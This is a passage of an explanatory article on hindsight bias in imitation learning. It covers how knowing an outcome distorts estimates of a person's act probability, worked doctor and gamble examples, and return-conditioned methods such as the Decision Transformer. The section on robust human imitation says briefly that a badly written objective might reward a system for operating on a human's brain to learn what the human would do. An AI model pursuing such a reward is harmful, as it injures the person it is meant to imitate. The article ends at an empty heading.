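# Hindsight bias in learning from human imitation: why the probability of a human act should be estimated without knowing its outcome

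## What is hindsight bias in a model of a human?

Hindsight bias in a model of a human is an error in estimating how likely a person was to act in a certain way, caused by using facts that came to light only after the person chose. The error matters most in imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which engineers train a system, called an imitator, to act as a particular person or group would. An imitator acts on its estimates of what people do, so a wrong estimate leads to wrong behaviour.

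Suppose a patient comes to a doctor with tiredness and a little weight loss. Most doctors would order blood tests and ask the patient to come back in a month. This doctor also orders an abdominal scan, which is unusual on so little evidence, and the hospital finds a tumour early enough to remove it. A model then has to estimate how likely the doctor was to order the scan.

Suppose the model uses only what the doctor could have known during the appointment: the symptoms, the patient's history, and the doctor's own habits and training. Its estimate is then the *act probability*, P(a|s), the probability of the act a given the situation s. This should be low for an unusual test. If the model also takes into account that the hospital found the tumour early, the estimate rises sharply, because tumours of this sort are seldom found early without a scan, so the early discovery is strong evidence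 that somebody ordered one. The higher number is an *outcome-informed estimate*, P(a|s,o), where o is the outcome.

An insurance investigator who has lost the paperwork and wants to work out whether a scan took place should use the higher number. But an imitator faced with the next tired patient needs to know what doctors like this one do with patients like this one, and the higher number is the wrong estimate of that.

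Knowing the outcome can also lower the estimate. If the patient had returned a year later with advanced cancer, that would have been evidence that the doctor never ordered the scan, and the outcome-informed estimate would be lower than the act probability. If the act had no effect on the outcome, the two are equal. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), a paper on how learning systems can tell which of their acts mattered, formalises this point under the name "hindsight distribution". The outcome-informed estimate also depends on how the outcome is described. "The hospital found the tumour early" allows for other ways the tumour could have been found, but "the scan showed a tumour" already includes the act, so the estimate is exactly one, however rarely doctors order such scans.

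### Policies and generative models

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible act a probability in each situation. The doctor has a policy in this sense, even though nobody has written it down. It uses probabilities because the same doctor, faced with the same patient, would not do the same thing every time. The choice might depend on a case report read that morning or on the length of the queue. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Schroecker and Isbell, 2020) defines imitation learning as learning a policy equivalent to an expert's from a record of situations and the acts the expert took in them. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats this as ordinary prediction, with the situation as input and the expert's act as the correct output. Its known weakness is that the imitator's own acts change the situations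 it meets next, so small mistakes can lead it into situations that the expert's record does not cover.

When people would act differently in the same situation, a single best guess imitates them poorly. If half of all surgeons would operate and half would wait, an average of the two doesn't describe what any surgeon does. Engineers therefore often use a *generative model*, which can produce new examples that resemble its training data and occur in roughly the same proportions. The lecture slides of Stanford CS224R (2025), a course on deep reinforcement learning, set out the basic recipe: collect demonstrations from an expert, train a generative model of the expert's actions, then deploy that model as the policy. During training, engineers adjust the model to maximize the logarithm of the probability it assigns to the demonstrated acts.

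This recipe avoids hindsight, even though every act in the training data lies in the past and the engineers know all of them, because the model receives the situation and assigns its probabilities before the real act is used to score them. Over many cases, the best attainable score goes to a model that gives each act the probability with which people really choose it. A model that put 90 per cent on the scan would therefore score badly on all the patients whom doctors sent home with a blood test. Hindsight bias enters when the inputs include something later than the choice, or when the procedure that works out an act's probability uses the act itself.

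Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *How common is imitation?* (2016) that most machine learning already imitated humans, with reinforcement learning the main exception. His examples were object recognition systems, which copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation systems, which copy translators. A more direct version of the task is to predict what one individual will decide. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, gave language models a person's demographic details and the preceding dialogue and had them predict that person's choice. The predictions reproduced two human biases, sensitivity to how a question is framed and preference for the status quo, as well as the increase in both when participants were under mental load. In their tests, the GPT-4 family predicted people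 better than the newer GPT-5 did. A good imitator has to copy people's errors too, so the act probability should not take into account whether the doctor was *right* to order the scan.

### Two ways for hindsight to get in

The term "hindsight bias" comes from psychology. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) defines it as the tendency of people who know how an uncertain situation turned out to rate that outcome as having been more probable than do people who judge the same situation without knowing. Strictly, this bias concerns how foreseeable the tumour was, whereas an imitator needs to know how likely the scan was. The two are easy to confuse, because anyone who comes to feel that the tumour was obvious all along will also feel that a competent doctor would naturally have looked for it. Medical Xpress (2012)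 reported an experiment that comes close to the imitator's task, in which people who had seen a sharp version of a photograph greatly overestimated how many others would spot the human figure in a blurred one.

Knowledge of an outcome can reach a model even when nobody tells it the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) studies tests of medical AI whose cases are built from hospital records. Doctors write much of each record after they know the diagnosis, and they include what turned out to matter. The researchers gave four language models different descriptions of the same admission for each of 1,053 emergency patients and asked them to pick the diagnosis from 50 groups. When the description used only information available around arrival, the models were right 25.4 per cent of the time on average. This rose to 39.7 per cent with a summary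 in the style that existing tests use, which one of the four models had written from the later records, and to 45.3 per cent with the history from the discharge summary. The gaps stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the names of diagnoses from all the texts.

Zhu and colleagues treat that gap as an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the database holds no bedside history from the moment of arrival, and some of the telling details may be things the patient said to the doctor at the time. They also measured diagnosis, not predictions of what doctors do, but an imitator of doctors would learn from this type of record. Its designers could leave out every test result and diagnosis, believe they were estimating P(a|s), and still get something closer to P(a|s,o), because the outcome had shaped the description of the situation.

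Knowledge of the act affects the estimate in a different way, and can do so without any knowledge of the outcome. Suppose the model is given the fact that the doctor ordered the scan, but not what the scan showed. It generates a good explanation, in which the doctor years ago lost a patient whose illness began with the same vague complaints, was reminded of that patient by the weight loss, and decided to make sure. A doctor thinking along those lines would almost certainly order a scan, so the model gives the scan a high probability.

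The model has left out how likely the doctor was to think along those lines in the first place. On most days, with most tired patients, the old case would not have come to mind. The act probability has to cover every train of thought the doctor might have had, each weighted by its likelihood, including the many ordinary ones that end in a blood test. Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like the doctor's train of thought a *latent variable*. Almost any act, however odd, looks natural given a story chosen to fit it, and the model found this story only by searching for a train of thought that would lead to a scan.

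Once one knows that the doctor ordered the scan, the probability that the doctor ordered it is one, but nobody would report that by mistake. The tempting mistake is to report how probable the act is assuming its best explanation is true. This is harder to spot because the number is below one and comes with reasons, so it looks like a proper estimate.

Asking the doctor may not avoid this problem, because people's accounts of their own choices have a similar flaw. Sawa, Cremer and colleagues ran three experiments, with a total of 500 participants, on how people remember decisions they have just made. Within minutes, participants selectively forgot guesses that had turned out to be wrong. Their errors suggested that they reconstructed past decisions from a mix of what they remembered, what they believed they would have decided, and what they would decide now. A doctor's recollection of why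 the scan seemed sensible may therefore contain both kinds of hindsight before any model uses it.

Machine-learning researchers also use the term "hindsight bias" for errors close to this one. Schroecker and Isbell apply it to Hindsight Experience Replay, a training method in which a system that misses its goal learns from the attempt as though the place it reached had been the goal. In their example, the system has to walk round a cliff, and random disturbances sometimes knock it sideways. Because attempts that end in a fall are given new goals afterwards, the system learns about the real goal only from the walks that succeeded. It therefore underestimates the danger and takes the short path along the edge. Its error is about how well an act will turn out. Zhu and colleagues mention another use of the term, for a model under evaluation that has seen data from the future. The term has no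 established use for a model's estimate of what a person was likely to do. It is a convenient label for an error whose parts researchers have described separately, in work on human judgment, in work on learning from outcomes, and in a problem about imitation that AI alignment researchers posed in 2016.

### The problem of robust human imitation

That year Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed eight open problems in making capable AI systems do what their operators want, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of the problems was "robust human imitation", which was motivated by pessimism about the alternatives. Writing a complete objective for a powerful system by hand seemed impossibly difficult. Having the system learn people's goals was hardly safer, since it was hard to see how anyone could be confident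 that it had learned the true goals rather than similar ones that differed in cases nobody had checked. A cautious system would at least stop and consult a human when in doubt. Taylor and colleagues proposed extending this idea by making the system's whole objective to do what a trusted human would have done after some time to think.

Yudkowsky, in *Imitation-based agent*, credits Christiano with inventing this type of system. He says it appeals because present training methods suit it and because it might avoid the undesirable behaviour that comes with an AI pursuing goals of its own. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano argued that imitation need not limit a system to what humans can do unaided. The people giving the demonstrations can themselves use AI systems, so what the imitator copies may go far beyond unaided human ability. He was more worried that learning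 to imitate is often harder than doing the task by other means, and Taylor and colleagues had the same worry. To imitate an engineer designing a new kind of jet engine, a system might need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and building that model could be much harder than training a system to do the engineering.

Even if imitation is feasible, what a trusted human would have done cannot be measured directly. A badly written objective might even reward the system for operating on the human's brain to find out. Taylor and colleagues reduced the difficulty to whether any measurable objective always gives a system a higher score for imitating the human better.

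Hindsight can make a candidate objective fail that test by raising an imitator's score without improving the imitation. Suppose two imitators of the doctor are graded on old cases. One gives the scan the small probability it really had. The other works from records influenced by later knowledge, so it gives the scan a high probability in just those cases where the doctor ordered one, and it gets the better grade. With a new patient, about whom nobody has written anything in retrospect, the second imitator loses its advantage and may well be the worse of the two.

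Careful record-keeping would fix that example, but the grader would still know the act, because it can't grade a prediction without knowing what the person did. Taylor and colleagues' formal version of the problem shows why this is awkward. A system receives a question in ordinary language and has to answer as one particular human would, having seen many earlier questions with that human's answers. Taylor and colleagues wanted a statistical guarantee that the system would eventually answer well and continue to do so, and elsewhere in the agenda they considered guarantees as strict as no significant mistakes after a certain period. One could count how often doctors order scans, but a written answer of any length is practically unique, so the grader has to work out how much probability the imitator's distribution gave to the exact words the human wrote. If the imitator reaches its answers through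 hidden trains of thought, that probability is a sum over all the trains of thought that could have ended in those words, usually far too many to go through.

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, which discusses the same question-and-answer problem, describes a possible solution called "retrodiction". It scores the imitator by an estimate of that probability, but requires that it be possible to show "in hindsight" that the human's actual answer was likely. Showing this means starting from the known answer and looking for thinking that could have produced it, as the model did with the doctor's scan. For the score to be fair, the grader has to count how improbable that thinking was before anyone knew the answer.

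## How does knowing the outcome change the estimated probability of an act?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, links the act probability to the outcome-informed estimate. In a situation s, the chance that a person takes the act a and the outcome o then follows is P(a|s) × P(o|s,a): the chance of the act, times the chance of the outcome given the act. One can also work out the chance of the same combination starting from the outcome, as P(o|s) × P(a|s,o). The two products must be equal, and dividing both by P(o|s) gives

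P(a|s,o) = P(a|s) × P(o|s,a) / P(o|s)

Learning the outcome therefore multiplies the act's estimated probability by a ratio: the probability of the outcome after this act, divided by its overall probability in that situation, P(o|s). *Hindsight Credit Assignment* uses this ratio to measure how relevant an act was to what followed. The ratio can't exceed 1/P(o|s), so only a rare outcome can raise an estimate many times over.

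The formula is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that the person takes the act divided by the probability that the person does something else. Writing the formula once for the act and once for its absence, and dividing one by the other, makes P(o|s) cancel:

odds of a, given s and o = odds of a, given s × P(o|s,a) / P(o|s,not a)

To illustrate the doctor's case with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 patients have the same vague symptoms. All of them have a tumour, but the doctor has no way of telling. The doctor orders the scan for 10 per cent of them. The hospital catches the tumour in time with probability 0.9 if the patient is scanned and 0.1 if not, because something else sometimes reveals it.

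| | Tumour caught | Tumour missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No scan | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The doctor's policy is to order a scan 10 per cent of the time, and learning the outcome doesn't change that policy. Before anyone knows the outcome, the odds of a scan are therefore 1 to 9. A catch is nine times more likely with a scan than without, so learning of a catch raises the odds to 1 to 1, a probability of 50 per cent. A miss is nine times less likely with a scan, so learning of a miss lowers the odds to 1 to 81, or about 1.2 per cent.

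The factor of nine is the same however often the doctor orders scans, but hindsight inflates the estimated probability of unusual acts proportionally more. For a doctor who scans 1 patient in 100, news of a catch raises the estimate from 1 per cent to 8.3 per cent, more than eight times the doctor's actual rate. For a doctor who scans half of all such patients, the same news raises the estimate from 50 to 90 per cent, which is less than double.

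In *A Probabilistic Framework for Model-Based Imitation Learning*, Shon, Grimes and colleagues (2004) separated these two probabilities in software for a robotic head that followed a person's gaze. Their "prior model" gives the probability of an instructor's act from the current state and the instructor's goal, so it corresponds to a policy. Their "inverse model" also uses the state that came next. Inverse models are hard to learn directly because several acts can lead from one state to the same next state, so they calculated theirs from the prior model by Bayes' rule. The inverse model is useful for choosing a movement that will produce a desired position, but it doesn't give the probability that the instructor would have made that movement.

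### Averaging over outcomes

The hospital catches 18 per cent of the tumours and misses 82 per cent. Weighting the two outcome-informed estimates by those frequencies gives 0.18 × 50 per cent plus 0.82 × 1.2 per cent, which is 9 per cent plus 1 per cent. That is exactly the act probability of 10 per cent. The same holds for any list of outcomes that covers every possibility without overlap:

sum over o of P(o|s) × P(a|s,o) = P(a|s)

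The sum counts every occasion on which the person took the act, grouped by what happened next. Averaging over the outcomes with the right weights therefore keeps outcome information from biasing the estimate.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* keeps the outcome-informed estimate separate from the act probability and uses both. One of its theorems shows how to recover the value of an act from everything that happens under the existing policy, including the cases where the person did something else. The method weights each later reward by the ratio of the outcome-informed estimate to the act probability. If each caught tumour counts as a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.18. The ratio for the scan is 50/10, or 5, and 5 × 0.18 gives 0.9, the true chance that a scan leads to a catch. The ratio for not scanning is 50/90, and multiplying it by 0.18 gives 0.1, the true chance of a catch without a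 scan. The paper also proves that a correction term built from such ratios adds no bias to training.

Hindsight estimates average out to the original probability, but hindsight still gives an imitator an advantage in scoring. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the average logarithm of the ratio of the estimate made with the outcome to the one made without it equals the mutual information between act and outcome. In the doctor's case, this is 0.21 bits per patient, out of 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether the doctor ordered a scan. Under a logarithmic score, an imitator that sees outcomes will therefore beat one that reports the doctor's true probabilities by an average of 0.21 bits per past case.

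The averaging fails if someone fixes the outcome at a desired value. If a model is asked what the doctor would do for the next patient, supposing that the hospital catches the tumour, it will estimate a 50 per cent chance that the doctor orders a scan. Systems that condition on success work this way. The estimate does not match how often this doctor orders scans, although scanning half the patients might well save lives.

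A missing outcome can also distort the estimate. Suppose engineers train a model on records that include the outcome, then use it on a new patient whose outcome field is blank. If their software reads the blank as "not caught", the model will estimate the probability of the scan at 1.2 per cent. To get 10 per cent, they would have to average the model's estimates for "caught" and "not caught", weighted 18 to 82.

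Those proportions have to come from the doctor's own patients. An engineer who took the weights from a hospital that scans everyone, where doctors catch 90 per cent of these tumours, would estimate 45 per cent for this doctor. Weights from a hospital that scans nobody would give 6 per cent. This is why the outcome-informed estimate in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* is always for one particular policy.

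### How an outcome comes to carry information about an act

In the example so far, the scan causes the catch. An engineer can easily spot this kind of outcome because it comes after the act and is usually recorded separately.

An outcome can also be informative about an act that had no effect on it, because the person noticed something connected with both. In a variant of the example, the later discovery is whether the patient already had a tumour on the day of the appointment, which no scan can alter. Of 1,000 tired patients, 100 have a slight swelling under the ribs, which the doctor feels but doesn't write down. The doctor scans 64 of those 100 and 36 of the other 900, so the overall rate is still 10 per cent. Tumours are present in 50 of the patients with a swelling and 50 of those without, and the swelling is the doctor's only clue to which patients have one. On average, the doctor will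 have scanned 32 of the first 50 and 2 of the second. Learning that a patient had a tumour therefore raises the estimated probability of a scan from 10 to 34 per cent, because a patient with a tumour is more likely to have had a swelling.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a smaller example of how a hidden cause can mislead an imitator. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model of the expert's games that lacks this knowledge correctly predicts that the expert opens each box half the time and always wins. When the model plays, it picks a box at random, then treats its own pick as evidence that the prize is inside, as it would be if the expert had made it. The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is one half.

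Ortega and colleagues propose treating the system's own act as an intervention, written do(a), which carries no information about what the expert knew. They point out that conditioning on a desired outcome leads to the same delusion. Wanting an outcome is no evidence about hidden facts, but a model that conditions on the outcome will still change its estimates of them. If an imitator of the doctor were told to assume that each patient had a tumour, it would order scans as though it had felt a swelling in half its patients.

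The misleading fact doesn't have to come after the act. In an example from *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), an expert turns right whenever a certain reading points east. An eastward gust of wind causes both, but the imitator can't detect the gust and treats the reading as the reason for the turn, so it turns into walls when the wind changes.

Selection is harder to notice because the data may contain no recorded outcome to delete. Suppose a hospital archive keeps only the files of patients whose tumours the doctors caught. It will hold 180 of the original 1,000, and in 90 of them the doctor ordered a scan. Every file has the same outcome, so even a model that sees only symptoms and acts will learn from this archive that the doctor scans half of all such patients.

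*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling task in which the records contain three acts in equal numbers. The first always pays 1, the second is a gamble that sometimes pays 1 but loses on average, and the third is also a losing gamble. Keeping only the records with a payment of 1 doubles the safe act's share to two thirds, leaves the second act's share at one third, and eliminates the third act. Anyone who checked only the second act's share would therefore find no sign of hindsight, but the remaining records still misrepresent that gamble because they include only its wins.

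Developers now routinely select for success when training language models, often by having a model produce many answers and training it further on the good ones. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, notes that when outcomes depend partly on chance, this method selects "lucky draws" from the environment as well as the acts, and an imitator can repeat the acts but not the luck.

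The wording of a record can also reveal the outcome, as with the discharge summaries in Zhu and colleagues' study. Filtering recollections by people's confidence in them may not help. Sawa and colleagues found that participants selectively forgot their wrong guesses without noticing, and that this forgetting affected their confidence in their memories.

### When the two probabilities agree

The outcome-informed estimate equals the act probability when the outcome is as likely after the act as it is overall (P(o|s,a) = P(o|s)). Unless separate influences happen to cancel out, this requires that the act has no effect on the outcome, that no fact missing from s is connected with both, and that nobody chose or worded the records based on the outcome. The two also agree whenever the person's choice was certain. For example, if the doctor always scans patients like these, learning about the tumour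 cannot change the estimated probability of a scan.

The two probabilities can also be so close that the difference doesn't matter. Russo gives the example of a choice between two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time. If people choose each equally often, the options account for 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the successes, almost the same shares as before. Russo proves that the size of the shift depends on how much success rates vary from act to act. Hindsight therefore distorts an estimate most when people have most reason to care which act someone took. The average squared proportional change in the act probabilities equals the square of the ratio of the success rates' standard deviation to their average. This is 0.0001 for the two options and about 1.8 for the doctor, whose patients have a 90 per cent chance of a catch with a scan and 10 per cent without.

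Paster and colleagues prove a similar-sounding condition for success. A system trained to act as people did when they reached a goal will reliably reach it only if knowing that they reached it adds nothing, beyond their acts, to predictions of the chance events along the way. If a scan always caught the tumour and nothing else ever did, chance would play no part and the condition would hold, so a system told to catch the tumour would order the scan and succeed. But the outcome-informed estimate of the scan's probability would be 100 per cent, even for a doctor who orders it one time in ten.

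### Choosing the information set

An estimate's *information set* is the facts we take as given when making it. In P(a|s), it is everything s stands for. The term comes from game theory, where it means a group of positions that a player can't tell apart because of a hidden move. Ortega and colleagues credit John von Neumann with understanding the causal problem behind information sets by 1944.

The probability of an act depends on what information is used to estimate it. For the doctor who feels for swellings, the probability of a scan is 10 per cent given the written chart. Given what the doctor detected by touch, it is 64 per cent for some patients and 4 per cent for the rest. Including the case report the doctor read that morning and the length of the queue moves it closer to zero or one. Including the doctor's decision to order the scan, made a moment before signing the form, leaves hardly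 any uncertainty. All of these facts existed when the doctor chose, so an estimate based on "what the human knew" still needs an argument for which facts to include.

If some of that knowledge has been lost, the outcome can be legitimate evidence of it. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, makes this argument about juries that have to decide what a manufacturer knew before an accident. The accident is evidence of what the manufacturer knew if the manufacturer was in a position to know about the danger and is now unable or unwilling to tell everything. In the paper's imaginary experiment, someone tosses a coin to choose between an urn with 75 red balls and 25 black ones and an urn with the reverse. One group privately sees a ball drawn from the chosen urn and then put back. An outsider should think it 50 per cent likely that this ball was red. Then everyone sees a second ball drawn from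 the same urn, and it is red. The outsider should now give the mostly red urn a probability of 75 per cent, so the probability that the group saw a red ball rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 per cent.

Hedden similarly argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* that a railway employee or a therapist observes things first-hand that no jury briefing can fully convey, so the outcome is evidence of what they saw. In the doctor's case, half the patients with tumours had a swelling, so the outcome-informed estimate is the average of 64 and 4 per cent, which is 34 per cent. A court that can't find out about the swelling should use that figure to estimate how inclined the doctor was to scan a patient who turned out to have a tumour.

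Sanchirico and Hedden disagree about whether the outcome is still informative once all of the person's evidence is known. Sanchirico holds that the outcome is useful only as a proxy for what the person knew, so it adds nothing once that has been established by other means. In the example, the doctor scans 64 per cent of patients with a swelling, whether or not they have a tumour. Hedden replies that one can have all of someone's evidence and still be unsure what it supports. An analyst who can't remember a statistical formula might be unsure whether a person's cancer risk is 0.999 or 0.001, and learning that the person developed cancer should shift the analyst towards the higher figure. That seems right, but it concerns how strongly the evidence pointed to cancer, whereas an imitator's designers want to know how doctors respond to such evidence. They can learn that from the acts of many doctors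 without knowing any outcomes.

An imitator in use can't rely on the outcome as a proxy for missing facts, so it has to work from information that it will also have for the next patient. If it has only the chart, 10 per cent is the correct probability of a scan, but the imitator is still a poor substitute for the doctor. Scanning 100 of the 1,000 patients at random would reach about 10 of the 100 who have tumours, whereas the doctor's 100 scans reach 34. If the designers add the swelling as an input, someone will have to examine every new patient for it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates factors that only the expert could see, because of poor record-keeping or the expert's own knowledge, from disturbances that the expert couldn't see either. Better records can supply only the first. More information isn't always better,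 since some safety guarantees weaken when a predictor has too much information about the person.

Deleting the outcome from the inputs is therefore not enough. Even in records that nobody selected or reworded afterwards, a blood result may carry the date of the appointment although the doctor first read it the next morning, so it looks like something the doctor knew at the appointment. A careless deletion can also remove too much. The doctor's hope of catching a tumour early and any private guess at the chances are about the outcome, but they belong in s because the doctor had them when choosing and they influenced the choice. Shon and colleagues accordingly included the instructor's goal in their prior model and left out the state the instructor later reached.

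Economists have measured how much this choice can matter. *What do Exporters Know?* (Dickstein and Morales, 2018) studied how firms decide whether to export, which depends on the profits they expect, and found that firms differ in what they know about foreign markets. If a researcher assumes that firms foresaw more than they did, and a firm stayed out of a market that proved profitable, the researcher may conclude that entering it must have been expensive. The working-paper version estimated the fixed costs of exporting for Chilean firms using a method that doesn't require the researcher to specify what firms knew. These estimates were 65 to 85 per cent smaller than those from methods that require it.

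Researchers can sometimes test an assumed information set against behaviour. Han, Kaido and Magnolfi (2024), in *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents*, developed a statistical test of whether people had at least the information in a proposed baseline, and applied it to US airlines. If the rest of the economic model is right, a rejection is evidence that the baseline includes something people did not know. A pass does not show what else they knew, so it would not settle whether the doctor had felt a swelling.

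## What happens when a system acts on an outcome-informed estimate?

Some systems act on outcome-informed estimates by design. Engineers train a model to estimate P(a|s,o) from records of what people did and how things turned out. To choose an act, the engineers set o to the outcome they want, on the assumption that it will happen, and the system does whatever the estimate then makes likely.

The best-known system of this type is the Decision Transformer (2021). It has the architecture of a language model but learns to continue sequences of situations, acts and payoffs. Each act in the training data is labelled with the total payoff from that point on, and the model learns to predict the act from this label and the history so far. When the system is in use, the future payoff is unknown, so the operator enters a target, usually a high one. The system takes the predicted act, reduces the target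 by any payoff it receives, and repeats with the reduced target.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a version of the Decision Transformer that replaces the transformer with a small, simple neural network, which predicts the act from the current situation and a target payoff. It matched the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of simulated movement tasks with far fewer parameters, which suggests that the performance comes mainly from conditioning on the payoff rather than from the transformer. Both versions are appealing because they are trained by ordinary prediction, without estimating the long-run value of each act.

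Engineers can get the same policy without giving the model a target, by deleting the failures and training a plain imitator on the remaining records. The hospital archive in the previous section kept only caught tumours, so an imitator trained on it would scan half of all patients, as would a model conditioned on a catch. Russo shows that, in general, the policy that best predicts the acts in successful records is P(a|s,o) with success as the outcome. An operator can later change the target of a model that is given one, but the filtered model's target is fixed in training.

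### A gamble

In a constructed example, people choose between a safe act that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, half as much as the safe act, and people take it 10 per cent of the time. A typical set of 1,000 records looks like this:

| | Payoff 0 | Payoff 1 | Payoff 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
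| Gamble | 95 | 0 | 5 | 100 |

A plain imitator gambles 10 per cent of the time and earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 on average. Only five records match the target "the payoff was 10", and all five are gambles, so a model given that target always gambles and earns 0.5 on average.

The model's estimate is correct, because everyone who won 10 had gambled. The mistake is using that estimate to choose an act. More data or a larger model would not help. If the chance of winning were one in a million, a model with enough records to include a win would still gamble every time and earn almost nothing.

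The result depends heavily on the target:

| Target | How often the system gambles | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain imitator) | 10% | 0.95 |
| Payoff was 10 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Payoff was 1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Payoff was 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Payoff was more than 0 | 0.55% | 0.997 |

Targeting the best possible payoff and targeting the worst lead to the same behaviour, because only gamblers ever receive either one. Targeting any payoff above zero works well, since 900 of the 905 people who received something had played safe. But every row except the first gives a badly wrong estimate of how often people gamble. A target of 10 overstates it by a factor of 10, and a target of "more than 0" understates it by a factor of 18.

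Russo's theory explains why systems conditioned on some targets do better than the people in the records and systems conditioned on others do worse. He proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the rate of success. This holds for the target of 10, which the plain imitator wins in 0.5 per cent of rounds and the system that always gambles wins in 5 per cent. But the operator wanted a high average payoff, and winning 10 was a poor proxy for that.

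The theory also gives a safe way to turn payoffs into successes, which is to count each record as a success with a probability proportional to its payoff. In the example, a payoff of 10 always counts and a payoff of 1 counts one time in ten. That leaves the 5 winning gambles and about 90 of the safe acts. A system trained on these records gambles 5.3 per cent of the time and earns 0.974, a small but guaranteed improvement on 0.95.

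A stricter threshold can beat this safe method, up to a point. Russo constructs a case with 100 options, of which 99 average 0.5 but mostly give results near 0 or 1. The other option reliably gives about 0.9. If engineers keep only the attempts above a fairly high threshold, the reliable option clears it most often and performance rises sharply. If they raise the threshold further, the erratic options clear it more often than the reliable one, and the trained system performs worse than the behaviour it learned from.

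### Separating luck from choice

The standard tests of these methods used simulated robots and Atari games, in which chance plays little part. Paster and colleagues argued in 2022 that this had hidden the problem, and they built three tests in which luck mattered. The first was the three-act gambling task described earlier. In that task, a system told to get a payoff of 1 takes a losing gamble a third of the time. The gamble loses 2.5 on average, and the system's average loss over all rounds is 0.17. The second test was Connect Four against an opponent with a 20 per cent chance of being unable to use the rightmost column. The third was a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048.

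The best possible average score was 1 in all three tasks. With its target score tuned for the best result, a Decision Transformer scored −0.02 on the gambling task and 0.57 on 2048. Conservative Q-Learning, a method that estimates the value of each act, scored 1.0 and 0.70. On 2048, the Decision Transformer performed the same with 5 per cent of the data as with all 5 million steps, as one would expect if the problem is that its estimates are conditioned on the outcome.

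Their remedy, ESPER, replaces the payoff label with one that luck can't affect. One network sorts the records into groups. A second network predicts what the environment will do next, and training penalises the first whenever knowing the group makes that prediction easier. The groups can therefore reflect the player's actions but not chance outcomes. Each record is then labelled with its group's average payoff, and the policy is trained on those labels. In the constructed gamble, the ideal groups would be the records of gambling, with an average of 0.5, and the records of playing safe, with an average of 1. The highest available target would then be 1, and a system given that target would play safe.

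ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four and 0.81 on 2048. Its margin over the Decision Transformer on Connect Four is unclear, because the Decision Transformer's best score is 0.8 in the paper's results table but no more than 0.2 in its text. Paster and colleagues warn that ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and that adversarial training, which gives two networks opposing objectives, can be sensitive to its settings.

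Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) objected in *Dichotomy of Control* that averaging can merge two different ways of behaving that happen to earn the same amount. Their method conditions on a learned summary of the future instead of a payoff. Training requires the summary to have no mutual information with any reward or next state, given the history and the latest act. The summary can therefore describe what the player later did, but not the player's luck. To act, the system draws many possible summaries, estimates the average payoff for each, and uses the one with the highest estimate. They prove that the system will, on average, earn what it predicts if the data reflect the real environment and training finds the exact optimum.

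One test illustrates the equivalence between conditioning and filtering with two slot machines. The better machine pays with probability 1 − p and the worse one with probability p, but the player in the records chose the better one with probability p. If p is 0.1, the player won 9 per cent of all rounds on the better machine (0.1 × 0.9) and 9 per cent on the worse one (0.9 × 0.1), so conditioning on a win makes the two look equally good. The payoff-conditioned system and an imitator trained only on wins both ended up indifferent between the machines, while the new method came close to the best possible result for every value of p tested. When p is 0.1, indifference still improves on copying the player, because it wins half the time rather than 18 per cent of the time.

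The other tests gave less clear results. Yang and colleagues used a game in which a player crosses a frozen lake and sometimes slips sideways, and they mixed random moves into the recorded play. With 30 per cent random moves, their method did about as well as the Decision Transformer. With 70 per cent, the Decision Transformer did little better than plain imitation, while their method still performed reasonably well. In simulated robot tasks with added noise, their method helped most on the harder tasks.

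Both remedies are designed to achieve a high payoff, so neither produces a system that imitates people. In the slot machine example, the corrected system always plays the better machine, which the recorded player chose one time in ten. For predicting what people do, it is simpler to estimate the probability of an act without using its outcome.

According to the economics survey, conditioning on a high payoff favours acts with a chance of a very large payoff over acts with a high average payoff. The survey also reports that systems that do this find the best policy only if chance plays almost no part or the target equals what the best policy would actually earn. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) describes the same failure in games against an opponent, where a high recorded score may reflect the opponent's weak play. An earlier remedy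 conditioned on the score a player could secure against the strongest opposition, but its calculation of that score is accurate only in games without chance.

Language models are now the most important application of success filtering, and luck is less of a problem there because each word a model writes is added directly to the text, so the environment contributes no randomness. Russo shows that in this case a model that closely matches the successful records will succeed nearly as often as the theory predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to training on human preferences, which it describes as conditioning on preferred outcomes at large scale. On that view, luck comes back in if raters judge an answer by what happened after someone followed it. Even without luck, filtering changes what the model represents. If a model makes arithmetic mistakes as often as people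 do and engineers train it further on its correct answers, its arithmetic improves but it models people less accurately.

### Conditioning on a forecast

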